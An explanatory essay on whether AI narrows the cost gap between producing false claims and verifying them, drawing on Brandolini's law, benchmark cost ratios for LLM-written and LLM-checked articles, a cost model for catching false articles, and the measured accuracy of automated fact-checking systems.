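# Can AI shrink the cost gap between producing claims and verifying them?

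## Why does refuting a claim usually cost more than making it?

Fact-checking, peer review and auditing all depend on verification, which means establishing whether a claim is true, false or undecidable on the available evidence. Verification that shows a claim is false is called refutation. Generation means producing the claim. Both verification and generation take money or time, and the cost ratio is the cost of verifying an item divided by the cost of generating it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and answer in ordinary language, have made generation cheaper. They have also made verification cheaper, particularly when they run as agents that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search, though a cheap check can still give the wrong answer. If both costs fall tenfold, the ratio doesn't change.

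A joke from Iceland is a fair example of how the costs fall. In 2016 Iceland's football team knocked England out of the European Championship. Nine months later an Icelandic doctor, Ásgeir Pétur Thorvaldsson, joked on Twitter that the win had set off a baby boom, and news outlets widely repeated the claim. A tweet like that takes perhaps twenty seconds to write. Anyone who wants to show that it is false has to:

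1. decide how large a rise would count as a boom;
2. work out which dates of birth to look at, given that pregnancies vary by weeks;
3. get the birth records for those dates;
4. get records for the same season in earlier years, because births rise and fall over the year anyway;
5. test whether any difference is larger than chance alone would produce in so small a country;
6. write up the answer and get it in front of people who enjoyed the story.

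Two medical researchers, Victor Grech and Gwinyai Masukume, published a statistical refutation in the journal *Early Human Development* in December 2017, about nine months after the tweet.

### Brandolini's law

The complaint got its current name from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer who wrote in January 2013 that "the amount of energy needed to refute bullshit is an order of magnitude ..." or about ten times as much. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Brandolini had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a talk show. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, when he wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, but showing what it left out took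 long and dry dissertations.

Brandolini's law is an adage, and its factor of ten is a figure of speech. Brandolini named no unit of energy and took no sample of claims. The newsletter Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Individual cases fall far from ten in both directions. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that had taken its maker, a pineapple importer, 15 minutes. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of 96. Kaiser, a commenter on the Columbia post, declared the law false because mathematicians need very little time to reject obviously wrong proofs of famous problems. Another commenter raised what seems the more serious difficulty, that most nonsense convinces nobody, so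 nobody bothers to refute it. The cases people remember when they quote the law are the ones that convinced people, and those are likely to be the hardest to refute.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" before Brandolini used the word. In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay published as a book in 2005, he found its essence in "indifference to how things really are". His example is Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied, with disgust, that she had no idea how such a dog feels. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel awful. As Frankfurt reconstructs Wittgenstein's reaction, her fault was that she was not even trying to describe the feeling accurately. A liar has to believe that he knows the truth and has to fit the falsehood in among the true things around it. A bullshitter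 does not have to do either, and will make up the surrounding context as well. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth.

The distinction matters to a checker because bullshit need not be false. A checker who notices that a speaker does not care about the truth still has to check the claim, along with any context the speaker invented. Frankfurt does not claim that bullshitting is easy, and he explicitly warns that the bullshitter's freedom does not necessarily make the task easier than the liar's. The claim that refuting bullshit takes more effort than producing it comes from Brandolini.

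Refutation gets harder as the number of claims grows. Eugenie Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, described what happened when biologists agreed to debate creationists such as Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. The creationist would talk for 45 minutes or an hour, and the biologist could answer only a fraction of it. Scott called this the "Gish gallop". One of her examples is the remark that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The remark takes one sentence, but to answer it the biologist has to explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolution, not whether it happened, and then that a famous name is no substitute for a good argument. The audience keeps track of whatever goes unanswered, which Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. In Scott's later definition, which the National Center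 for Science Education (NCSE) reprinted in 2023, the galloper's information may be "accurate or not", which is close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described.

A Gish gallop can work even when refuting a claim takes much less than ten times as long as making it. Suppose a speaker makes one claim a minute for 45 minutes, and each takes four minutes to answer. An opponent with the same 45 minutes can answer eleven claims, leaving 34 unanswered. Scott proposed limiting debates to one agreed topic, with ten minutes for the claim, five for the rebuttal and two for a reply. She reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone proposed this format. She also found creationists much easier to handle on radio, where it was possible to interrupt.

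### Where the extra cost comes from

The claimant saves the most work by skipping the research, and this saving comes more from carelessness than from generation itself. A demographer who wanted to write one true sentence about Icelandic births in March 2017 would first have to do nearly everything on the checker's list, so making the claim would take about as much work as checking it. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) makes a similar point about formal grammars, which are sets of rules that determine which strings of symbols belong to a language. Producing any string that obeys the rules is trivial, but producing one that also meets further constraints can be as hard as analysing a string, or harder. The analyser always works under constraint because someone else has chosen the string. Fact-checkers are in the same position because they don't choose the claims, though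 this is only an analogy, since Peyrichou's subject is grammar and not truth.

Refuting a claim can also require a large search. Yates had no single place to check the pineapple importer's claims and had to take them one at a time, telephone experts, transcribe the interviews and write up the results readably. A commenter on the Columbia post argued in terms of entropy that there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, and that some of the wrong ways fit all the data anyone has collected. A claim like that is very hard to refute, even though people can easily come up with it by chance.

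The checker also has to meet a higher standard of proof. The blogger's own example in *bullshit asymmetry principle* is cold fusion, where a single experiment with odd results drew enormous attention and finding out what had gone wrong took a lot of work. Statistics can give a rough measure of the extra work. If a study's estimated effect is just significant, it lies about two standard errors from zero. A repeat of the same size that finds exactly zero effect has a margin of error that reaches the original estimate, so it barely contradicts the first study. Ruling out an effect half as large requires half the margin of error. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that takes four times as many subjects. Ruling out an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

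A checker can often save a lot of work by showing that a claim is unsupported rather than false. The same blogger notes that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that beautiful parents are no more likely than others to have daughters, but fairly easy to show that the published evidence that they are more likely is extremely weak. Whether that is enough depends on what people want to do with the claim.

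Finally, a correct refutation still has to reach people and persuade them. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, more than 92,000 people shared a false story that the bomb had killed a student who had survived the Sandy Hook school shooting, despite many attempts to debunk it. The Columbia commenters disagreed about whether to count this kind of effort in the case of Brian Wansink, a discredited researcher on eating habits. Kaiser thought many of Wansink's errors were elementary and easy to spot, and the blogger agreed that exposing them had taken less effort than the decades Wansink spent on the work. A third participant wanted to include the effort of erasing Wansink's conclusions from popular belief, which would make the total vastly larger. Kaiser answered that most of the energy had gone into getting powerful people to act. Both sides have a point, but they are counting different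 things. Establishing that a claim is false is verification, while spreading the news is a separate task that it makes sense to leave out of the cost ratio. The blogger adds that people who bullshit are also more likely to attack their critics, and some critics decide that it is not worth the trouble.

### The case that refuting is easier

Some people, including Elliot Temple, think that Brandolini had it backwards. Temple's philosophy, Critical Fallibilism, builds on the work of Karl Popper. His *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* calls an argument decisive if accepting it means rejecting the idea it criticises. A million black ravens do not prove that all ravens are black, but one white raven contradicts it. Similarly, an aeroplane with many good features can still crash because of one engine fault. Criticism is therefore easier than proof, since a proof has to deal with every possibility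 and a criticism only has to find one error.

"Brandolini's Law", an entry in a dictionary of Temple's philosophy, argues that people believe the law because they imagine arguments as a points system, in which a claim gets +10 for each supporting point and the critic has to find enough minuses to outweigh the total. Temple rejects this scoring because an unsupported claim starts at the level of random noise, so a critic who replies "Source?" has said enough, with less effort than the claimant spent. The entry concedes exceptions, since clear counterexamples are not always available and a liar who fabricates sources can force a critic to do real research.

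Readers of Temple's essay objected that single observations are sometimes wrong, as with the Martian canals or cold fusion, so someone has to check the sighting of a white raven too. Temple replied that "decisive" means enough to reach a conclusion for now, not infallible. That seems logically fair, but checking the sighting still takes work.

Temple and Brandolini compare refutation with different things. Temple compares it with proving a claim, or at least with creating an idea that works, while Brandolini compares it with merely asserting a claim. They can both be right if asserting a claim takes the least effort, refuting it takes more, and proving it takes the most. Asking "Source?" is an excellent reply to a stranger with a theory, but it doesn't settle whether the theory is true. A patient who has read that some drug cures COVID-19 needs to know whether it does, not just that the person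 who posted the claim gave no reference.

Many problems in computer science, such as factoring, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The obvious way to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 23 primes fail. The 24th is 89, and 8,633 divided by 89 is 97. Anyone who has the pair can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. For a 20-digit number, trial division may have to run through the roughly 455 million primes up to ten billion, while multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit products and some addition.

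The pair 89 and 97 is a certificate, meaning evidence attached to a claim that lets anyone check it quickly. Once someone has found the certificate and shared it, nobody who has it needs to repeat the search. A formal proof that a computer can check is a more elaborate certificate.

Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, a point for which Wei cites Brandolini. Wei's best example of a task that is harder to check than to do is proposing a diet. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits the general population would take years. Wei also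 observes that preparation can shift a task from one group to another. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check tracks real quality closely and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Wei supports the law with the history of AI benchmarks but does not measure the relationship. If the law is roughly right, AI will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, like Sudoku, and more slowly on those that are hard to check, like evaluating the bison diet.

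Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, but many people would need longer to confirm a correct grid than to fill the 81 squares with random digits, which takes a minute or two. A random grid is still easy to refute, because the checker can reject it at the first repeated digit in a row. The rules are public and exact, and everything the checker needs is on the page.

### Four claims

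Checking a claim takes little work when the claim comes with a certificate or is precise enough for one counterexample to refute it. It takes a lot of work when the claim is vague, or when the evidence is scattered, private or missing. The subject matter makes less difference than one might expect, as some examples show.

A checker can reject the false factorisation 8,633 = 83 × 103 in seconds, because the factors' last digits multiply to 9 and 8,633 ends in 3. The claim "8,633 has a prime factor below 50" is also false, is no harder to write, and is still pure arithmetic. But it doesn't specify a factor, so a checker using trial division has to try all 15 primes below 50 before rejecting it.

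Much the same is true of quotations. Suppose someone claims that Jonathan Swift wrote that a lie can travel halfway around the world before the truth gets its boots on, and cites *The Examiner* for 9 November 1710. The checker can open that issue and find that the line is actually "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it", with no mention of boots. If the claimant gives no reference, the checker has to search everything Swift wrote, and some of his letters may not survive. Finding that a version with boots appeared in the *Portland Gazette* in 1820, 75 years after Swift died, makes the attribution look doubtful but doesn't refute it.

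How hard a statistic is to refute depends a lot on its wording. "Births in Iceland doubled in the last week of March 2017" could be refuted with one table of birth records. "Iceland had a baby boom" is harder to refute with the same records, because its defenders can change the dates, pick another baseline or decide that a small rise counts as a boom. Some statistics have no public records behind them. If a company announces that nine in ten customers would recommend it but keeps the survey private, an outsider can do little except ask to see it.

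A rumour about a motive is the worst case. Suppose a minister resigns on grounds of health, and someone posts that the real reason was a scandal about to break. Economists distinguish between verifiable and unverifiable information, which the blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?*, on Overcoming Bias, illustrates with the weather. People can insure against rain tomorrow, and courts can enforce the contract, because whether it rains is verifiable, while whether someone feels discouraged tomorrow is not. Motives are unverifiable too. The checker can ask the minister, who will deny the rumour whether or not it is true, and can look for documents. An email might confirm the story, but it is hard to think of one that would refute it, and finding none is what one would expect from a well-kept secret. After a week of work, the checker may have to conclude that nobody outside can tell. Temple's "Source?"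 would have got about as far with no work, though it would do little for readers who had already made up their minds about the minister.

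## What does each side pay when AI does both jobs?

Jeff Yates spent three days checking a pineapple importer's 15-minute video, which gave a cost ratio of 96, but that was one video. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the costs of writing and checking thousands of articles, with AI doing both.

Seven LLMs wrote false articles from scratch on each of 60 topics in the news between January 2025 and March 2026, such as the return of measles, central bank decisions and mass displacement by wildfires. They also rewrote true articles to make them misleading. The full set has 5,880 articles, though the models refused some requests and the cost figures cover only usable articles. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web to check whether each article's claims had support and whether the people and institutions in it were real.

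An average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check. Huang and colleagues give the ratio as 12.4, close to Brandolini's factor of ten, but the average covers a wide range.

| Model that wrote the article | Generation (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
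| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |

Nearly all of this variation comes from the cost of writing. Articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost over 30 times as much to write as articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, while Grok's cost only 1.4 times as much to check as Gemini's. The same model checked every article, so the ratio of 169 is partly due to using a more expensive model to check a cheaper one's work.

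Search fees made up about two thirds of the checking cost, so switching to a cheaper checking model would save at most about a third. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, which implies four or five searches per article. If the checking model had been free, the average ratio would still have been about 8, and the ratio for Grok's articles over 100. With free searches instead, the average ratio would have been about 4.4. A company with its own search engine would presumably pay much less than 2.5 cents per search.

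The checking costs are less reliable than the generation costs, which come directly from the model providers' responses. Huang and colleagues estimated the checking model's fees from the length of the agent's transcripts and applied one search company's price to every search, including searches that found nothing. The generation costs leave out refused requests, which makes fabrication look slightly cheaper than it is, at least with models that often refuse.

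A more serious limit is that the 17.86 cents is spent whether or not the verdict is right. Huang and colleagues treat the agent's verdicts as signals, not ground truth, and their figures don't include human review or the consequences of a mistake. The agent also left some claims undecided, and in those cases the money paid only for an attempt. The invented articles tended to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with experts who do not exist. It is easy to confirm that the Federal Reserve exists, but much harder to show that no such expert ever advised it. Settling some of the claims would require a specialist or unpublished records, and the agent had neither.

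### Eighteen cents in human time

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, the US median pay for those jobs was $28.98 an hour in May 2024. At that wage, 18 cents pays for about 22 seconds of work.

Good measurements of how long a human check takes are hard to find. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 readers with AI-assisted tools spent an average of 24.3 minutes on a session with a data-heavy article and reached about six verdicts each. At a reporter's wage, that comes to $11.74 a session, or just under $2 a verdict. But these readers were not professionals and did not have to publish anything. For professionals, *Specious Sites* (2023) gives the time to check a story only as "hours". Professional checks also take more than one person's time. Every organisation interviewed for *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020),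 a report by the British fact-checking group Full Fact, had at least one other editor review each check, and some had up to six layers of editing.

If research and writing take three hours and review takes one, wages alone come to about $116, or 650 times the price of the machine's check. The true cost may be much higher. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, reported that Full Fact had received $171,800 for 96 checks under Facebook's fact-checking programme, or about $1,790 each. That fee presumably covered much more than the checkers' hours.

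If AI cuts the costs of producing and checking a claim by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose a person on a reporter's wage can make up a false article in 20 minutes, at a cost of $9.66. If checking it takes four hours, checking costs 12 times as much. When AI does both jobs, each costs roughly 650 times less, so the ratio is still about 12.

The price of a check matters in its own right because budgets are limited. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations in 71 countries. Nearly three quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during the year. An organisation that spent $500,000 a year on nothing but checks could buy about 4,300 at $116 each, while an LLM could write that many false articles for about $62.

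At 18 cents each, the same $500,000 would pay for 2.8 million checks. People can only read so much, so cheaper writing need not increase the number of articles that reach a large audience. A checker who can afford to cover all of those articles might be content with a ratio of 12, but only if the checks are reliable enough to use without much human help.

### What it costs to catch a false article

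Fabricators pay only for the false articles they write, but checkers must also pay to check sound ones because they don't know in advance which articles are false.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 articles and 50 of them are false. The base rate, the share of all articles that are false, is then 5%. A machine checks each article for 18 cents. It flags 40 of the 50 false articles, so its recall, the share of false articles it catches, is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound articles, so its false-positive rate, the share of sound articles it wrongly flags, is 10%. A person then reviews each flagged article for $20, which pays for about 40 minutes of a reporter's time. For simplicity, assume the reviewer is always right.

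The machine costs $180, and having people review 135 articles costs $2,700. The editor therefore spends $2,880 to catch 40 false articles, or $72 each. If people checked all 1,000 articles without the machine, the editor would spend $20,000 and catch all 50 false articles, or $400 each.

Most of the machine's flags are wrong, even with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Only 40 of the 135 articles it flags are false, so its precision, the share of flagged articles that really are false, is about 30%. Sound articles outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so flagging 10% of the sound articles produces more flags than catching 80% of the false ones.

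The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let c be the cost of a machine check, h the cost of a human review, π the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Of all the articles in the pile, a share πr are false and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are sound and flagged. People review both kinds, so the average cost per article is c + h[πr + (1 − π)f]. Only the share πr produces a catch, and dividing by it gives:

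cost per false item caught = c/(πr) + h[1 + (1 − π)f/(πr)]

The expression in square brackets is the number of reviews per catch, which equals one divided by the precision. In the example, the machine part is $0.18/0.04, or $4.50. The human part is $20 × 3.375, or $67.50.

Human review therefore accounts for 94% of the cost. Even if the machine were free, the cost per catch would fall only from $72 to $67.50. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to about $29, because people would review only nine or ten sound articles and precision would rise to 81%. As long as a person reviews every flag, each catch will cost at least $20.

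The cost per false article caught also depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows this cost at different base rates, with the other numbers unchanged from the example.

| Base rate | People check everything | Machine first, 10% false positives | Machine first, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4,000 | $563 | $115 |
| 5% | $400 | $72 | $29 |
| 50% | $40 | $23 | $21 |

Real piles of claims differ at least this much, depending on who assembled them. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that roughly half of the posts that social media users questioned were accurate. In a collection of 118,112 claims from professional fact-checks, only 8% were rated true, since professionals mostly select claims that turn out to be wrong. Machine screening would save almost no work on a pile like the professionals', because people would still have to review nearly all of it. Screening saves the most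 work in an unsorted pile where falsehoods are rare, although catching each one there still takes a lot of work.

The cost per catch also leaves out the ten false articles that the machine missed. People would have to check the 865 articles it passed to find them, at a cost of $1,730 per catch. An editor who wants to catch every false article therefore gains nothing from the machine. It helps a lot if the budget covers only 135 reviews, because the machine's selection contains 40 false articles, while 135 articles picked at random would contain about seven.

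Articles the machine can't classify also add to the cost. Suppose there are another 100 of these, five of them false, and the editor sends them all to human reviewers. The extra reviews cost $2,000 and catch the five false articles, which raises the average cost per false article caught from $72 to about $108. This estimate favors the checker because it assumes that a $20 human review is enough to resolve each of these articles.

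The $72 is about 5,000 times the 1.45 cents it takes to write a false article. It covers the machine's checks on 25 articles and slightly more than three human reviews, so this is not a cost ratio for a single item. But the ratio is probably closer to what an editor would want to know than the 12.4 from VEX-Bench.

Checking raises the fabricator's costs too. If the machine catches four out of five false articles, a fabricator has to write five on average to get one through, which raises the cost per success from 1.45 cents to 7.25 cents. With 99% recall it would be $1.45, which is still cheap but a hundred times the original cost. Most of that increase comes from the last few percentage points of recall. The calculation assumes that fabricators can't learn which articles get through. If they can, they will write more of those and the machine's recall will fall.

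### One check for many copies

So far we have assumed that every article needs its own check, but many false claims are copies of earlier ones. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* describes looking for an earlier check as a routine step before any research. A claim that repeats or paraphrases a recently checked one may not need another check. If a $116 human check covers 10,000 copies, it costs about 1.2 cents a copy, which is less than the cost of writing one article with an LLM.

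Fact-checking organisations would probably save only a little money by borrowing each other's verdicts. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, and found 749 claims that both had checked in slightly different wording. If PolitiFact had borrowed all 749 verdicts from Snopes, it would have avoided about 7% of its checks. Recognising copies of a claim on the platforms where people share it would help more, and Full Fact's *Report on the Facebook Third-Party Fact-Checking programme* recommended that Facebook invest in better software for matching claims.

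The saving also depends on when the check appears. *Specious Sites* found that PolitiFact, on average, wrote about stories after their popularity had peaked. Fact-checkers can still reuse a late verdict on later copies of a story, but most readers may already have seen the earlier ones.

LLMs make it harder to reuse a check because they can reword a claim so cheaply that every copy looks new. Suppose a fabricator pays 1.45 cents each for 1,000 versions of a false story, or $14.50. If matching software recognises them all, the checker pays for one check. If it recognises none, the machine checks alone cost about $179. The two sides spend the same amount when the software recognises about 92% of the versions, because each of the remaining 8% costs 12 times as much to check as to write. If 50 versions go unrecognised and each needs a $20 human review, the checker spends $1,000 on those reviews,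 against the fabricator's $14.50.

Looser matching would recognise more rewordings, but it would also attach old verdicts to different claims. "Births in Iceland doubled in the last week of March 2017" resembles "Iceland had a baby boom" in wording and subject, yet birth records could refute the first and leave people arguing about the second. Full Fact accepts that a claim may need a new check if it has changed or if the old article is out of date. For example, a statement that inflation is rising might be false in May and true in June. Matching is therefore another kind of checking, with its own recall and false-positive rate, though it should usually be easier than checking a claim from scratch.

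### If verification stays tied to human time

The worked example holds the price of a human review at $20 while machines get cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on a similar assumption. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They use "verify" more broadly than fact-checkers do, to include making sure that an AI agent did what people wanted and did it safely.

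Catalini and colleagues model two costs. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result can't fall in the same way, because it depends on human attention and on how long it takes to see whether something worked. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "Measurability Gap". They argue that this gap is widening, and that people's capacity to verify AI output limits its economic value, however much the agents produce.

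The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that a person could verify in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks tend to fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. Companies have a reason to use AI for these tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. A VEX-Bench article that quotes an invented expert and takes a real expert to refute would belong in this zone.

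The supply of human verifiers may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are junior, so automating that work reduces the number of future experts. Meanwhile, current experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. Fact-checking has also been losing capacity for other reasons, mainly a lack of money. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from 464 in 2024.

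Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates "false confidence" because the systems share blind spots. Two checkers that each miss 20% of false articles will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same articles, the second checker catches no additional false ones, but an editor who sees that both approved an article will feel safer.

If the cost of producing claims falls exponentially and the cost of verifying them barely falls, the gap will widen, so the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the cost of verification will stay tied to human time. That assumption looks too strong as a general rule. In the worked example, the machine reduced human reviews from 1,000 to 135, or to about 50 with the lower false-positive rate, so the same reviewers could cover 7 to 20 times as many articles.

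Growth in the number of articles could cancel this gain. If the number doubled every year, a 20-fold gain would last a little over four years. To keep up for longer, the machine would have to pass an ever-smaller share of articles to people. As long as people confirm every correct flag, that share can't fall below the share of articles that are false and caught, 4% in the example. This minimum could well rise, since easier fabrication may increase the share of articles that are false. Catalini and colleagues' conclusion can therefore hold in a weaker form even if machines do most of the verifying, provided that some fixed share of the work still needs a person.

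The editor could drop human review and act on the machine's flags alone. The cost per catch would then be only $4.50, but with a 10% false-positive rate the editor would reject 95 sound articles to stop 40 false ones. With a 1% rate, the editor would reject nine or ten sound ones. Some editors might accept these errors if a flag only adds a label the writer can appeal, but fewer would if it means deleting the article.

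How far AI can replace human verifiers also depends on where the checker gets its evidence. The warning about common blind spots seems most convincing when the checker relies on what it learned in training, since the model that wrote the article may have learned the same mistakes. The VEX-Bench agent spent about two thirds of its budget on web searches, and a search can turn up a document that contradicts both models. But Huang and colleagues assume nobody has tampered with the search results. Someone who can produce articles for a cent or two each could publish a few hundred that support one another, and the agent might find them when it searches for evidence.

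Not every item needs separate human time, either. One person's verdict can apply to thousands of copies, and a machine can check a formal proof without human judgement about each step. Catalini and colleagues recommend investment in tools for monitoring AI agents, cryptographic records of where content came from, and publicly funded collections of verified facts. They also want companies to be liable for the harm their agents cause. Most of these measures are meant to make verification cheaper or to let people verify more with the same attention, so they would make little sense if the cost of verification could not fall. The widening gap is best read as a prediction of what happens if spending on verification does not keep pace with spending on AI agents, and Catalini and colleagues say explicitly that this outcome is not inevitable.

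## How accurate is automated fact-checking?

The hypothetical machine in the editor's example caught 80% of false articles and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. Real rates seem to depend less on the choice of LLM than on where the evidence comes from and which claims the system has to check. Systems do best when they are given the right document, worse when they have to search the web for it, and worst when the correct answer is that the claim can't be settled.

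### One claim through the pipeline

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a contest between automated fact-checkers with a November 2020 claim by Morgan Griffith, a US congressman, that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), research on automated fact-checking has concentrated on five tasks: spotting claims worth checking, finding earlier checks of the same claim, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and writing a justification. Systems that check whole articles also have to split them into separate claims.

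Griffith's claim is worth checking because emissions are measurable, but "previous years" is undefined. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives a similar example, "unemployment is rising", which leaves out the place and date. If a system guesses the place or date wrong, it will check a different claim from the one that was made.

Griffith's sentence can be checked whole, but most articles have to be split into separate claims. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, keeps an extracted claim only if it makes sense on its own, is specific enough to check, contains a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original. The last condition is hard to meet because splitting can lose the connection between claims. In the baby boom story, "Iceland beat England in 2016" and "babies were born in Iceland nine months later" are both true, but the link between them is false.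 Errors also accumulate across the parts. If a system judges each of five parts correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

The next step is to search. Many of the best systems in the 2024 contest first turned the claim into questions, such as what total US emissions were in 2007, instead of searching for the claim's own words. Some searched in several rounds, basing each query on what the last one had found. *DeepFact* (2026) describes FIRE, a 2025 system that either gives a verdict after a search or writes another query.

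A search can fail even when the evidence is online. One team in the contest found that in 297 of 500 practice examples, the software that copied text from web pages had garbled or missed at least one document that the checker needed. PDFs and videos were a particular problem. Sometimes the checker has to work out the reasoning behind a claim before searching. For example, the claim "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks" is based on the idea that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. A search for the effects of vaccines on sharks would miss this.

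The evidence on Griffith's claim was that total emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The 2018 figure is a preliminary estimate for carbon dioxide alone, while the earlier totals cover all greenhouse gases. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4%, the 2018 total would still have been 9% below the 2007 one. A checker has to notice that the figures cover different gases and decide how much a one-year rise matters.

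Automated fact-checkers can also make much cruder mistakes in weighing evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a system that concluded from repetitive search snippets that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. Another method ran one search instead of five, processed the top five results carefully and got the answer right.

The dataset's label for Griffith's claim is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers true statements that mislead by leaving out context. A system that answered "supported" would get no credit, although that answer is fairly easy to defend using the figures.

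The reasons a system gives for a verdict need checking too. The contest's organisers checked 20 cases from each of the top four systems, choosing only cases that an automatic test had failed to confirm. The winner's answers matched its documents in all 20 cases, but the fourth-placed system's did in only 12. In the other eight, it had typically taken a snippet out of context.

### Three tests and their limits

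*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test for this kind of system. Annotators wrote claims based on sentences from Wikipedia and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. Other annotators labelled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info", with advice to spend no more than two or three minutes on each. One claim, that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, takes two Wikipedia pages to confirm.

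The best of the original systems tested on FEVER gave the right label 51% of the time, and both the right label and the right evidence 32% of the time. Guessing would have given the right label 33% of the time. Later systems did much better, but FEVER doesn't measure how well they would do on claims that people actually make, because its claims average nine or ten words and the evidence is always in the introduction to a Wikipedia page.

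The AVeriTeC dataset contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each check into questions and answers, using only web pages that, as far as they could tell, were older than the claim. For the 2024 contest, the organisers added 1,215 newer claims. A system scored a point only if its verdict was right and its evidence was similar enough to the annotators'. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored 63%, against 11% for the organisers' baseline. In 2025 a system built on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, but accuracy is an easier measure than the contest score because it ignores the evidence.

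The 63% may be too high or too low because the method of comparing evidence was weak. It measured overlap in wording, and its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of a sample of the evidence. One system received a high score for evidence that directly contradicted the annotators' evidence, because it used similar words with different numbers. The method could also give no credit for good evidence that differed from the annotators'.

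Google DeepMind's SAFE, also from 2024, splits a long LLM answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one and uses GPT-3.5-turbo to judge it from the results. According to DailyAI, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of facts and cost a twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the crowd workers at most 79%. Shared mistakes, which the comparison counted as agreement, would lower both figures.

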